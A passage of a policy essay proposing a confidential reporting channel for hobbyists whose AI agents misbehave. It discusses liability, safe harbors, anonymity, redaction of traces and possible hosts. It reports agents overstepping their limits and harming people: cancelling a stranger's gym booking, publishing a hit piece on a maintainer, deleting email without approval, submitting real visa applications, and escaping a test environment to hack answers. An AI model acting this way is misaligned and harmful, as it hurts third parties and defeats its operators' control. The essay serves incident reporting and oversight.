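Bird's gym is in Australia, where two offences in the federal Criminal Code might apply to such cases, according to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*. One is causing unauthorised changes to data, and the other is accessing or changing "restricted" data without authorisation. Prosecutors must prove intention, which the firm thinks could be difficult when an AI model acted on its own. A defence lawyer could also question whether a booking was restricted if the software let any member cancel it. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that the person knew the access was unauthorised, which would be similarly hard to prove if the agent's actions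 surprised its operator.

An AI agent cannot be liable for what it does, because "Only a legal person can be liable at law," as the lawyer Hayden Delaney says in TNW's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*. Liability could fall on the operator, the developers, the model company or the gym, and there is little settled law on which of them is responsible.

In all three countries, the operator's legal position depends heavily on what they knew and when. Someone who watches an agent break into a system and lets it continue has a much weaker defence, as does someone who repeats the step on the live system to get better evidence. This is another reason for a reporting channel not to require amateurs to reproduce an event.

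A report also shows that the operator knew about the problem by a certain date. If the agent repeats the behavior a month later, the report could count as a warning the operator ignored. The operator should therefore stop the agent and change its permissions before filing. Staying silent offers limited protection, since the agent's log may show that the operator read about the incident.

### Lawsuits, accounts and jobs

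The CFAA also lets people sue over qualifying losses, usually of at least $5,000 within a year, and the cost of investigating a break-in can count. A place in a gym class is worth far less than that, but a security review of the booking system might cost that much. According to Alston & Bird, a recent California law generally stops people who used an AI system from avoiding civil liability by arguing only that it acted autonomously.

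Negligence claims depend on whether the harm was foreseeable. Legal experts interviewed for Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect negligence to be the main route for suing AI companies, and the article notes that foreseeability will be easier to argue as break-ins by agents become more common. Plaintiffs could use the same argument against individuals. After the publicity about the gym, an operator will find it harder to claim that such an incident was unforeseeable.

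Losing a model account is a more ordinary worry. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk about protecting outside researchers, Longpre said that people fear losing their accounts for breaking terms of service and that this has happened at many companies. A hobbyist who uses one account for several projects would lose access for all of them.

A report can also cause the operator trouble at work. They may have used a company laptop, an employer's API key or a customer's file, and the trace would show it. Even a project done at home can embarrass someone whose job involves computers, as happened to Summer Yue when millions of people read about her inbox.

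### Safe harbors for people who meant to test

Security researchers face similar risks, and some companies offer them a safe harbor, a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. In 2022, the US Justice Department adopted a comparable policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban the people who do it. Longpre and others proposed that companies voluntarily promise not to sue over good-faith research (a legal safe harbor) and not to suspend researchers' accounts for it (a technical safe harbor). *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

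HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbor for AI research in January, alongside its older one for security research. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action and to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised research. Under HackerOne's guidance, *Safe Harbor*, a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and may not withdraw the protection afterwards. A company has to switch on the AI version, and doing so does not add to the products researchers may test.

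An accident does not fit these terms. HackerOne defines good-faith security research as accessing a computer "solely for purposes of good-faith testing", investigation or correction of a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The AI version also covers testing. Bird was not doing research, because he was trying to get into a class, even though his agent claimed to have "tested" the cancel command.

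The labs' own terms are no wider. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's disclosure policy protects testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and that the company expects researchers to avoid deleting data. OpenAI selects its network of outside testers through applications. GitHub's wording comes closest, since the company promises not to take legal action over "accidental or good faith violations" of its bounty policy. But that promise would not help someone whose agent unexpectedly damages a project on GitHub, because it covers researchers who break the policy while looking for faults in GitHub itself.

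Each promise also binds only the company that makes it. Anthropic could forgive Bird for what happened on his Claude account, but it could not make promises on the gym's behalf.

A safe harbor for accidents would need different conditions. A model company or an online service could promise not to sue operators or close their accounts if they:

- did not ask for the harmful act
- stopped the agent when they noticed it
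- reported the event within a set number of days
- did not repeat it on anyone else's system.

These terms, like those that protect pilots, include a deadline and exclude deliberate acts. The first condition should allow for clumsy requests such as Bird's, because those are among the most instructive. Prosecutors could still act, and Cohen and colleagues report that a presidential order of June 2026 directs them to prioritize cases where people use AI to break into computers.

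### What the operator of MJ Rathbun said

One operator came forward after an agent had harmed a stranger, but only after the victim had made the case public. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer. Shambaugh had closed the agent's proposed change because the project requires a human to be involved in each contribution, and he had also set the task aside for beginners. The agent researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words that, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, accused him of bias and "gatekeeping".

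Shambaugh answered on his own blog. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he says that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, and had to retract the article.

Shambaugh didn't know whose agent it was, so he asked everyone running OpenClaw to check whether it was theirs. He invited the owner to write to him anonymously. To prove control of the agent without giving a name, he suggested that the owner put a unique key in the message and post the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

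The operator did write anonymously, six days after the attack, and Shambaugh published much of the statement. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts and with models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator gave it short replies such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent passed on the criticism, the operator told it to "act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

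The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but contained nothing about attacking people. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared.

Shambaugh puts the odds that the agent acted on its own at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a person was only pretending to be an AI at 5%. His best evidence for autonomy is the agent's public activity, which continued day and night for 59 hours, with the attack coming about eight hours in. But the operator could have sent it messages during that time, and outsiders have no logs beyond its activity on GitHub. The full trace would probably show which explanation is right.

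The operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond" between two denials in the statement. The operator almost certainly left out a "not", but an analyst would want to ask about that, and about why the agent was still running six days after the attack, which the operator never explained.

### Anonymous or confidential

The people who run a confidential channel know who sent each report but keep the name secret, while those who run an anonymous channel never find out. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun might not have written at all if they had had to use their own name, because thousands of people were angry about what the agent had done. Anonymity also protects reporters if someone breaks into the channel's files.

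The main drawback of anonymous reporting is that staff cannot ask the reporter questions unless the channel provides a reply code. The site displays a long random code when the report arrives and stores only a scrambled version of the code. The reporter returns a few days later, enters the code and sees any questions from staff. SecureDrop, a system that newsrooms use to receive leaks, works in a similar way. The method fails if the reporter loses the code or never comes back, and it is too slow if an agent is still doing damage.

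A relay is easier for the reporter. A forwarding service or a trusted person passes messages in both directions, so the analyst never sees the reporter's address. But whoever runs the relay knows who the reporter is, so they have to be as trustworthy as the people who run a confidential channel.

Reporters can also lose their anonymity without anyone noticing. Web servers commonly record visitors' internet addresses, so the channel's operators have to turn that logging off. A model company can use request IDs to find the right run in its logs, but also to identify the account behind it. The operators should withhold these IDs until the reporter agrees to release them, and explain why they are asking.

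Confidential intake lets an analyst phone someone who is frightened or confused, but a court may override the promise of confidentiality. Sparke Helmore lists subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify, among the ways that someone harmed by an AI company's breach could gather evidence. That person's lawyer might also send one to a reporting channel. Unless a statute protects the reports, the channel may have to comply or pay to contest the subpoena.

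NASA's practice of returning the identification strip to the pilot works well because NASA can't disclose a record it no longer has. An AI channel could similarly delete contact details when it closes a case, or after 60 days at the latest. It needs to do this on a fixed schedule, because destroying records after a legal demand arrives can itself be an offence. A court could still obtain the operator's own copy of the trace.

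Confidential intake with early deletion would serve most hobbyists better, since they will probably need help. The channel should also offer a reply code and recommend it on the first page to anyone whose agent entered a system without permission.

### Removing people from a trace

The operator's name is usually the easiest thing to remove from a trace, which can also contain other people's messages and private details. Pustozerova and colleagues note that incident reports must respect the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

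Suppose Tom Hallworth, the treasurer of a rowing club, asks his agent to draft a payment reminder to one member and wait for approval. The agent sends it to the whole club instead. The table shows part of an invented trace of the incident and a version fit to publish.

| In the trace | What it gives away | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| "Remind Priya about the £40 for the boat store, but show me first" | A member's name and debt | "Remind [member 1] about a payment, but show me first" |
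| /Users/tom.hallworth/rowing/arrears.csv | The operator's name and hobby | [home folder]/[club]/arrears.csv |
| The key for the email service | Access to the account | [key removed] |
| The model company's request ID | The operator's account, to that company | Omitted |
| Priya's earlier email, which says she has lost her job | A third party's private affairs | [private message about money] |
| A note in the agent's memory about a child's operation | A family member's health | [unrelated personal note] |
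| Sent at 21:14:07 on 2 November to 31 addresses | A match with the email in any member's inbox | Sent one evening in November to about 30 people |

The published version still shows the instruction to wait, the agent's failure to wait and the size of the mistake. Priya appears as "[member 1]" throughout, so readers can follow who received what. Hallworth should also replace the email key, because removing it from a report doesn't help if someone has already copied it.

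Software can find keys and email addresses fairly reliably, since most have a recognisable format. It has more trouble with a sentence like "ask the one who broke her wrist at the regatta", which identifies Priya to everyone in the club, so a person needs to read the trace before publication. The operator should remove working keys before sending the trace, but cutting messages that an analyst needs may do more harm than good.

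A trace can identify its owner even if it contains no names. Suppose one operator in 20 uses a particular local model, one in 100 uses an agent to help run a sports club, and one in 100 writes prompts in Welsh. If these traits are unrelated, only one operator in 200,000 has all three. Anyone who has seen that operator's forum post about using an agent at a Welsh rowing club can work out whose report it is.

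The operator of MJ Rathbun withheld their name but supplied a long statement and the agent's personality file. Shambaugh noticed spelling mistakes and a kind of apostrophe that suggested a word processor. He also found clues to the operator's location and demographic group. He kept these to himself because he did not want a witch hunt, but another reader might have published them.

The channel should therefore publish unusual details only if they help to explain the failure. Staff can often write "a local model" instead of the model's name. They should paraphrase anything the agent posted online, because searching for the exact words would reveal the account. The operator should also see the draft, since they know which details their friends would recognise. If the unusual combination caused the failure, staff can wait for similar reports and describe them together, or ask the operator to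 accept the risk of being identified.

### Warning the person harmed

Protecting the operator can leave someone else uninformed. The details the gym would need to restore the stranger's place on the waitlist would probably also let its vendor find Bird's account, so a reporting channel could hide his name from the stranger but not from the vendor.

Professions that promise confidentiality make exceptions. In the Tarasoff case of 1976, California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The law is unsettled on whether a similar duty would apply to a reporting channel for AI agents.

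Under its bounty terms, GitHub shares a researcher's identity with a third party only with the researcher's written permission. Before it shares even the non-identifying parts of a report with an affected third party, it notifies the researcher and gets the third party's commitment not to take legal action against the researcher. This works for a fault that can wait, but not for an emergency, such as an agent emptying a bank account, where negotiating first would delay the response.

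A channel could combine these ideas in four rules:

1. Before people file a report, the channel tells them what it may pass on without their permission.
2. If a warning could prevent an injury or a serious loss, staff send it at once, even if it exposes the operator.
3. If the harm is small but someone can still undo it, staff ask the affected service for a promise like the one GitHub requires, then pass on the details. If the service refuses, the operator decides.
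4. If nobody can undo the harm, the operator decides, unless the person affected has to act, for example by changing a leaked password.

Under the third rule, the stranger might never get their place in the gym class back. That is unfair to the stranger, but if operators learn that the channel will expose them over a gym class, the next operator may not report an agent that cancels medical appointments.

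The warning can be short. According to Sparke Helmore's summary, Australian rules on notifying people of serious data breaches require a description of the breach, the kind of information involved and advice on what to do. A channel could use the same outline without naming the operator.

### A route for outsiders

These rules help only if an operator reports. In the MJ Rathbun case, a channel open only to operators would probably have received no report until the story was already famous.

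Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He recognised an OpenClaw agent, had already removed his personal details from data brokers' files and could spend hours on a reply the same day. He predicted, "The next thousand people won't be ready." Publicity was his only way to reach the operator, and the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* says it came at "tremendous cost to his privacy".

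A channel therefore needs a second, shorter form for people affected by someone else's agent. They may not know the model or the software, so the form should ask for a link or screenshot, the time, the account that acted, and what they want to happen. Staff would save a copy of the public evidence, then ask the platform to forward a message to the account's owner. Shambaugh had to do much of this himself, including asking GitHub to keep the agent's account up as a public record.

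He goes further and wants rules that make any agent traceable to its owner. That would help victims, but operators who know anyone can look them up may be less willing to admit mistakes. Forwarding through the platform is a reasonable compromise, because the victim can reach the owner without learning their name and can still ask a court for the name if the harm is serious.

An outsider may also be wrong about what happened. Even Shambaugh, with all his evidence, left a 5% chance that no agent was involved. The channel should not publicly name an operator based on such a report. If the operator has reported the same event, staff can check the accounts against each other, but they should not tell the outsider that a second report exists. In a club of 31 people, just knowing it exists might reveal who sent it.

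## Who should run the channel and what reporters get back

How credible a promise to protect an operator's name is depends on who makes it. Pilots trusted NASA partly because it could not punish them, and people who build agents at home have no obvious equivalent. A government body, an industry group, or a nonprofit or university could run a channel for them. Whoever runs it will need the trust of people who have made embarrassing mistakes, money for analysts, and ways to get companies to act and to reach amateurs who have never heard of the channel.

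### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, pesticides and medicines, and described each system by seven dimensions. The table applies these dimensions to the three possible hosts. The entries show what each host would likely choose, but there are exceptions. For example, NASA is a government body, but its reporting system for pilots more closely matches the nonprofit column.

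| Dimension | Government body | Industry group | Nonprofit or university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal: learning or accountability | Accountability, if it is a regulator | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Mostly companies, to officials | Members, to a shared staff | Anyone, to analysts |
| Type of incident: safety, security or rights | Whatever the law lists | Mainly security | Any |
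| How far the danger got: hazard, situation, near-miss or harm | Mainly severe harm | Harm and some near-misses | Any stage |
| Enforcement: voluntary or mandatory | Often mandatory | A condition of membership | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity: open, confidential or anonymous | Open or confidential | Confidential | Confidential or anonymous |
| Action afterwards: sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Any of these | Sharing and some disclosure | Sharing and disclosure |

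A channel for amateurs depends on voluntary reports of near-misses, so a nonprofit is the best fit to run it. The policy goal matters most because it influences the other choices. Wei and Heim found that few systems combine learning with accountability, since people hesitate to describe their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. Regulators may also avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad.

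### Whom the reporting laws cover

Legislators have so far written AI reporting duties for companies. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, and developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to report serious incidents. A serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious damage to health, property or the environment, seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, or breaches duties that protect fundamental rights. The requirement doesn't cover near-misses. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties of a "deployer", so a hobbyist does not have to report anything.

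Article 85 still lets anyone complain to a national supervisory authority if they have grounds to think that somebody has infringed the Act. But a hobbyist whose agent misbehaves usually has no evidence that anyone broke the law.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident". The reporter gives the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. Officials must review reports from developers, but only "may" review those from the public.

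Few events at home would qualify as critical safety incidents, and those involving Summer Yue's inbox and Andrew Bird's gym class fall far short. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the four kinds require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

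In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said the event did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, although OpenAI notified the EU authorities.

New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law. The RAISE Act also created an agency, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the law. New Yorkers could write to DIGIT, as they could to any public agency, but the definition excludes almost every near-miss a hobbyist might describe.

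### Rules based on computing power

SB 53 applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. An early draft of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, used the same threshold for incident reporting, according to the LessWrong post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that such thresholds cannot account for agents. They would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which people use it. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running locally could power a worm, a program that spreads from device to device. This worm changed its strategy as it spread. They also mention Muse, Meta's system for agents, which reached over four million users within weeks of its September release.

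The gym case supports them. A small open-weight model with the same access might have cancelled the same booking and done the same harm to the stranger, but a law with a compute threshold would cover only the developer of the larger model.

Matias and Zhang add that the developer of an open-weight model often cannot observe incidents, so reporting should span the whole supply chain. For home-built agents, that chain would include the cloud company that hosts the model, the maintainers of the framework and the operators of the plug-in marketplace. Any of them might notice a pattern the developer never sees.

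A compute threshold is fairly easy for officials to check, and it spares small developers. Autonomy is harder to legislate for, because an operator can change it with one setting. A badly drafted law could make someone a regulated party for switching off confirmation messages on a home computer. It would be better to put duties on the companies in the chain and leave individuals free to report. Matias and Zhang warn that the RAISE Act gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports easier to file.

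### The White House task force

The federal reporting process in the United States grew out of some visa applications. Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice version did not load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August 2026. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes what happened after Anthropic disclosed this in October:

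- The Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents that involve their models and remedy any harm.
- At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report to federal officials.
- The next day three agencies published voluntary advice on incidents during the training and testing of agents.

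The task force describes disclosure as mandatory for all AI companies, but *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that its statement included no penalties or means of enforcement. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has 120 days for its work, which would end in mid-February 2027. As of 30 November, companies still decided how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

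The agencies' advice is more relevant to hobbyists than its intended audience suggests. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's explicit or implied limits. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The definition doesn't require an attacker or a fault in the code, so it fits Yue's lost instruction better than anything in the CVE rules. It fits Bird's case less certainly because the order of events is disputed.

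But the advice to open channels for reports of control incidents and for information from affected outsiders is meant for organisations that train or test very capable agents, and perhaps for those that deploy them. If Anthropic followed it, a hobbyist might get a better address to write to, though still only for agents that run on Claude. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a workshop with more than 400 participants, listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the subjects for future work, so the federal government has not yet settled what an ordinary user should do.

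How the government treats companies will also affect whether individuals trust it. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes the task force urging agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. That would encourage candour. But Michael has also threatened export controls against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. An operator whose agent has just broken into a stranger's account is unlikely to report it to an office he runs.

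A non-regulatory agency would be a better government host. It could have steady funding and legal protection for its reports, and could decide who needs to see each one. Wei and Heim describe how the US Coast Guard's National Response Center gives people a single place to report events as different as oil spills and railway accidents, then passes the reports to the right agencies. National borders would be a bigger problem for AI agents. For example, Bird and his gym are in Australia, while the company behind the model is American.

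### SAFE, the industry's draft

The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in July 2026, has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The draft came out on 4 August. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's reporting system for pilots as a precedent. In Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, Justin Boitano of Nvidia says that the "harness", the software around the model, can serve as an agent's flight recorder.

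SAFE's members would have to report when an AI system:

- accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

They would also report certain near-misses and preserve the evidence, including prompts, traces and tool calls. Axios gives the proposed timetable:

| Deadline | What the member does |
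|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the affected organisations |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Provides an update on repairs |

Cybersecurity Dive adds a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.

According to the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." That rule suits accidents with agents much better than the safe harbors for researchers, which protect people who meant to run a test. If Bird's agent had belonged to a member company, the company would have had to report the cancellation even if nobody had asked for it. Yue's agent stayed inside her account, so her case would probably count as a near-miss at most.

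SAFE has no formal safe harbor, so a member that hands over a detailed record of its own failure would have to rely on the other members' goodwill. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" about this. But large companies have lawyers who can decide what to disclose, which hobbyists generally lack.

Anyone can comment on the draft on GitHub. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) includes "independent security researchers" in SAFE's proposed membership, so members apparently don't need to belong to an organisation. But hobbyists are not necessarily security researchers, and a member's duties make little sense for a hobbyist. Yue could have sent a report within four business days, but she could not have provided an update on repairs to software that other people maintain. SAFE would need a separate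 class of reporter who can report an event without joining.

Until then, the best link between hobbyists and SAFE may be the framework project. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* lists OpenClaw among the alliance's first partners. Operators could report to OpenClaw, which could remove their names and pass on events that concern other members. This would also give SAFE a direct connection to the software on amateurs' computers, which most reporting schemes lack.

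SAFE is still a proposal, and the Open Secure AI Alliance's web page *AI security has to be built in the open* presents it as a request for comments. On 2 September the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, announced that the alliance had moved under its governance. The alliance had more than 120 member organisations in August, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were not among them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Unless they have since joined, SAFE could do little about a report on the behaviour of Claude, GPT or Gemini except forward it.

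An industry group can pay for a good channel, and its members can change their own products, but earning trust is harder. The draft recommends that no company control SAFE's findings and that government agencies join only as "non-controlling observers". Even so, an operator might be reporting a fault in a product made by the companies that pay for the channel.

### A nonprofit or a university

An independent host is the easiest of the three to trust because it sells no agents and cannot fine anyone. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) found that many researchers report a flaw to nobody, or to only one of the developers whose models have it, and proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to send reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI now does some of this forwarding, but a channel for amateurs also needs people to read traces and answer questions.

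The main weakness of a nonprofit host is that companies can ignore it. Wei and Heim make this criticism of existing independent databases, which lack industry and government support and often lack the information people need to learn from an event. The nonprofit should therefore sign agreements with the main model companies and framework projects before it opens the channel. Each company or project would name a contact, promise to answer within a fixed time and agree not to demand the operator's identity. OpenClaw would be a sensible first partner because it could put the report button in its software.

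A nonprofit also has no special protection from a subpoena. Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected reports from legal discovery, the process lawyers use to obtain evidence from the other side. Only legislators or courts can provide that protection. A government could do more for amateurs by passing a short law to protect the reports than by collecting them itself.

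The best arrangement is probably for a university centre or nonprofit to host the channel, a government to protect the reports, and companies to act on them. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT/CC already handles sensitive reports about other people's products with government money. A new host would need different staff and a wider remit, but it would have an existing arrangement to follow.

### Will hobbyists report at all?

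Hobbyists may not report near-misses, because nobody requires them to and writing a report takes up an evening. Evidence from other voluntary schemes partly supports this concern.

People mostly report problems to whoever is closest. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with product problems reported them to retailers or service providers 81% of the time, to manufacturers 26% and to government agencies 10%. MedWatch, the American system for reporting problems with medicines and medical devices, accepts reports from several groups, but one analysis estimates that 90% of the reports in its database come from device manufacturers, who are required to send them.

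NASA's system for pilots has received more than two million reports, which shows that people will describe their own mistakes. But most of the people who report fly for a living, and reporting may protect them from a penalty. Take-up of the similar scheme for American railways was low because companies declined to join, so it is weak evidence about individuals.

Drone hobbyists are a better comparison. They sent NASA about one report a year for every 14,000 registered flyers. If people who run agents reported at the same rate, one million of them would send about 70 reports a year, and four million would send about 290. The real rate could be lower because drone flyers have a regulator to worry about. It could also be higher because a button in the software is easier to find than a NASA form.

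Even 70 reports could be useful. In an emergency room study that Wei and Heim describe, healthcare staff identified most new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers identified some too. Operators may likewise report events that no company has seen.

The objection is therefore right about numbers, but it does not rule out a channel. It does mean that a new channel should be available in the agent's software, on the forums where people ask for help, and at the model companies' support desks, rather than only on a website that amateurs have to find.

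### Paying for it

If two analysts, a part-time lawyer and a secure website cost $500,000 a year, each report would cost about $7,000 with 70 reports a year, or about $1,700 with 290. A funder who judges the channel by its volume might close it after a year, or push the staff to collect more reports of little value. The number of reports that led to a warning, a repair or a safer setting would be a fairer measure.

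Relying on one funder is dangerous. The whole software industry depended on the CVE programme, yet its contract came within a day of expiring in 2025. A channel for agents could combine a government grant with contributions from model companies and foundations, with no contributor paying more than a third of the budget. Funders should commit the money for at least three years, since operators need time to learn that the channel exists and companies need time to act on the reports they receive.

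Matias and Zhang want strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest. For this channel, that should mean publishing who funds it and keeping funders away from individual reports. A company that funds the channel should receive reports about its own product on the same terms as any other company. The contract should also specify what happens to stored reports if the money runs out. Staff should delete names and unpublished traces before the channel closes, because a buyer of the charity's assets might not keep the charity's promises.

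### What comes back to the reporter

Some railway companies left their scheme because they thought it was ineffective, as Wei and Heim report. Operators of agents will also need to see results. Yue's case shows what a channel could send back, and when:

| When | What comes back | In Yue's case |
|---|---|---|
| At once | An acknowledgement, a case number and instructions for stopping the agent | How to stop OpenClaw on the Mac mini |
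| Within a week | An answer from an analyst | The software may have dropped the instruction to wait when it shortened the conversation |
| After a test confirms the cause | An alert to other operators | Do not rely on a chat message to prevent deletions |
| After 90 days, or sooner | News from the recipients | Whether OpenClaw has changed how it keeps safety instructions |

The acknowledgement can be automatic, but a human analyst should write the answer. The analyst should give the likely cause, say how sure they are, and suggest one thing the operator can change that day. If they cannot explain the event, they should say so rather than guess. The operator should also learn who received the report, so that they do not send it to the same companies themselves.

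Some recipients will not reply. GovAI recommends that governments require developers to plan repairs and check that the developers carry them out. A nonprofit cannot force anyone to act, but it can ask again after 90 days and publish how many reports each company received and answered. Companies should have a chance to correct these figures before publication. A company may have answered few reports because the reports were poor, so the figures should exclude any that the channel's own analysts could not support.

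Alerts help people who never report anything. The framework can show each alert to the operators it applies to, for example those who have connected an email account and turned off confirmation for deletions. Each alert should specify which setting or habit to change, because a general warning that agents are risky gives an operator nothing to act on. The channel should send few enough alerts that people still read them.

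A safer default setting can protect people who ignore alerts, if they install the update. THE Journal lists controls that SAFE might recommend after agents gain unintended access to real systems. They include blocking outgoing connections to destinations the operator hasn't approved, and stopping the agent automatically when the limits of its permission are unclear.

These controls would suit a company's test laboratory better than a personal assistant. Someone who asks an agent to find a free table for dinner cannot list every restaurant's website in advance, and an agent that stops whenever it is unsure would stop so often that operators would soon turn that default off. A narrower default could let the agent read any site but require approval before it deletes more than a few emails or cancels a booking, with a warning if the agent does not know whose booking it is.

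When OpenClaw makes such a change, its release notes could cite the numbers of the cases that prompted it. An operator who had reported one of those cases would recognise its number, and nobody else would need to know who had reported it.
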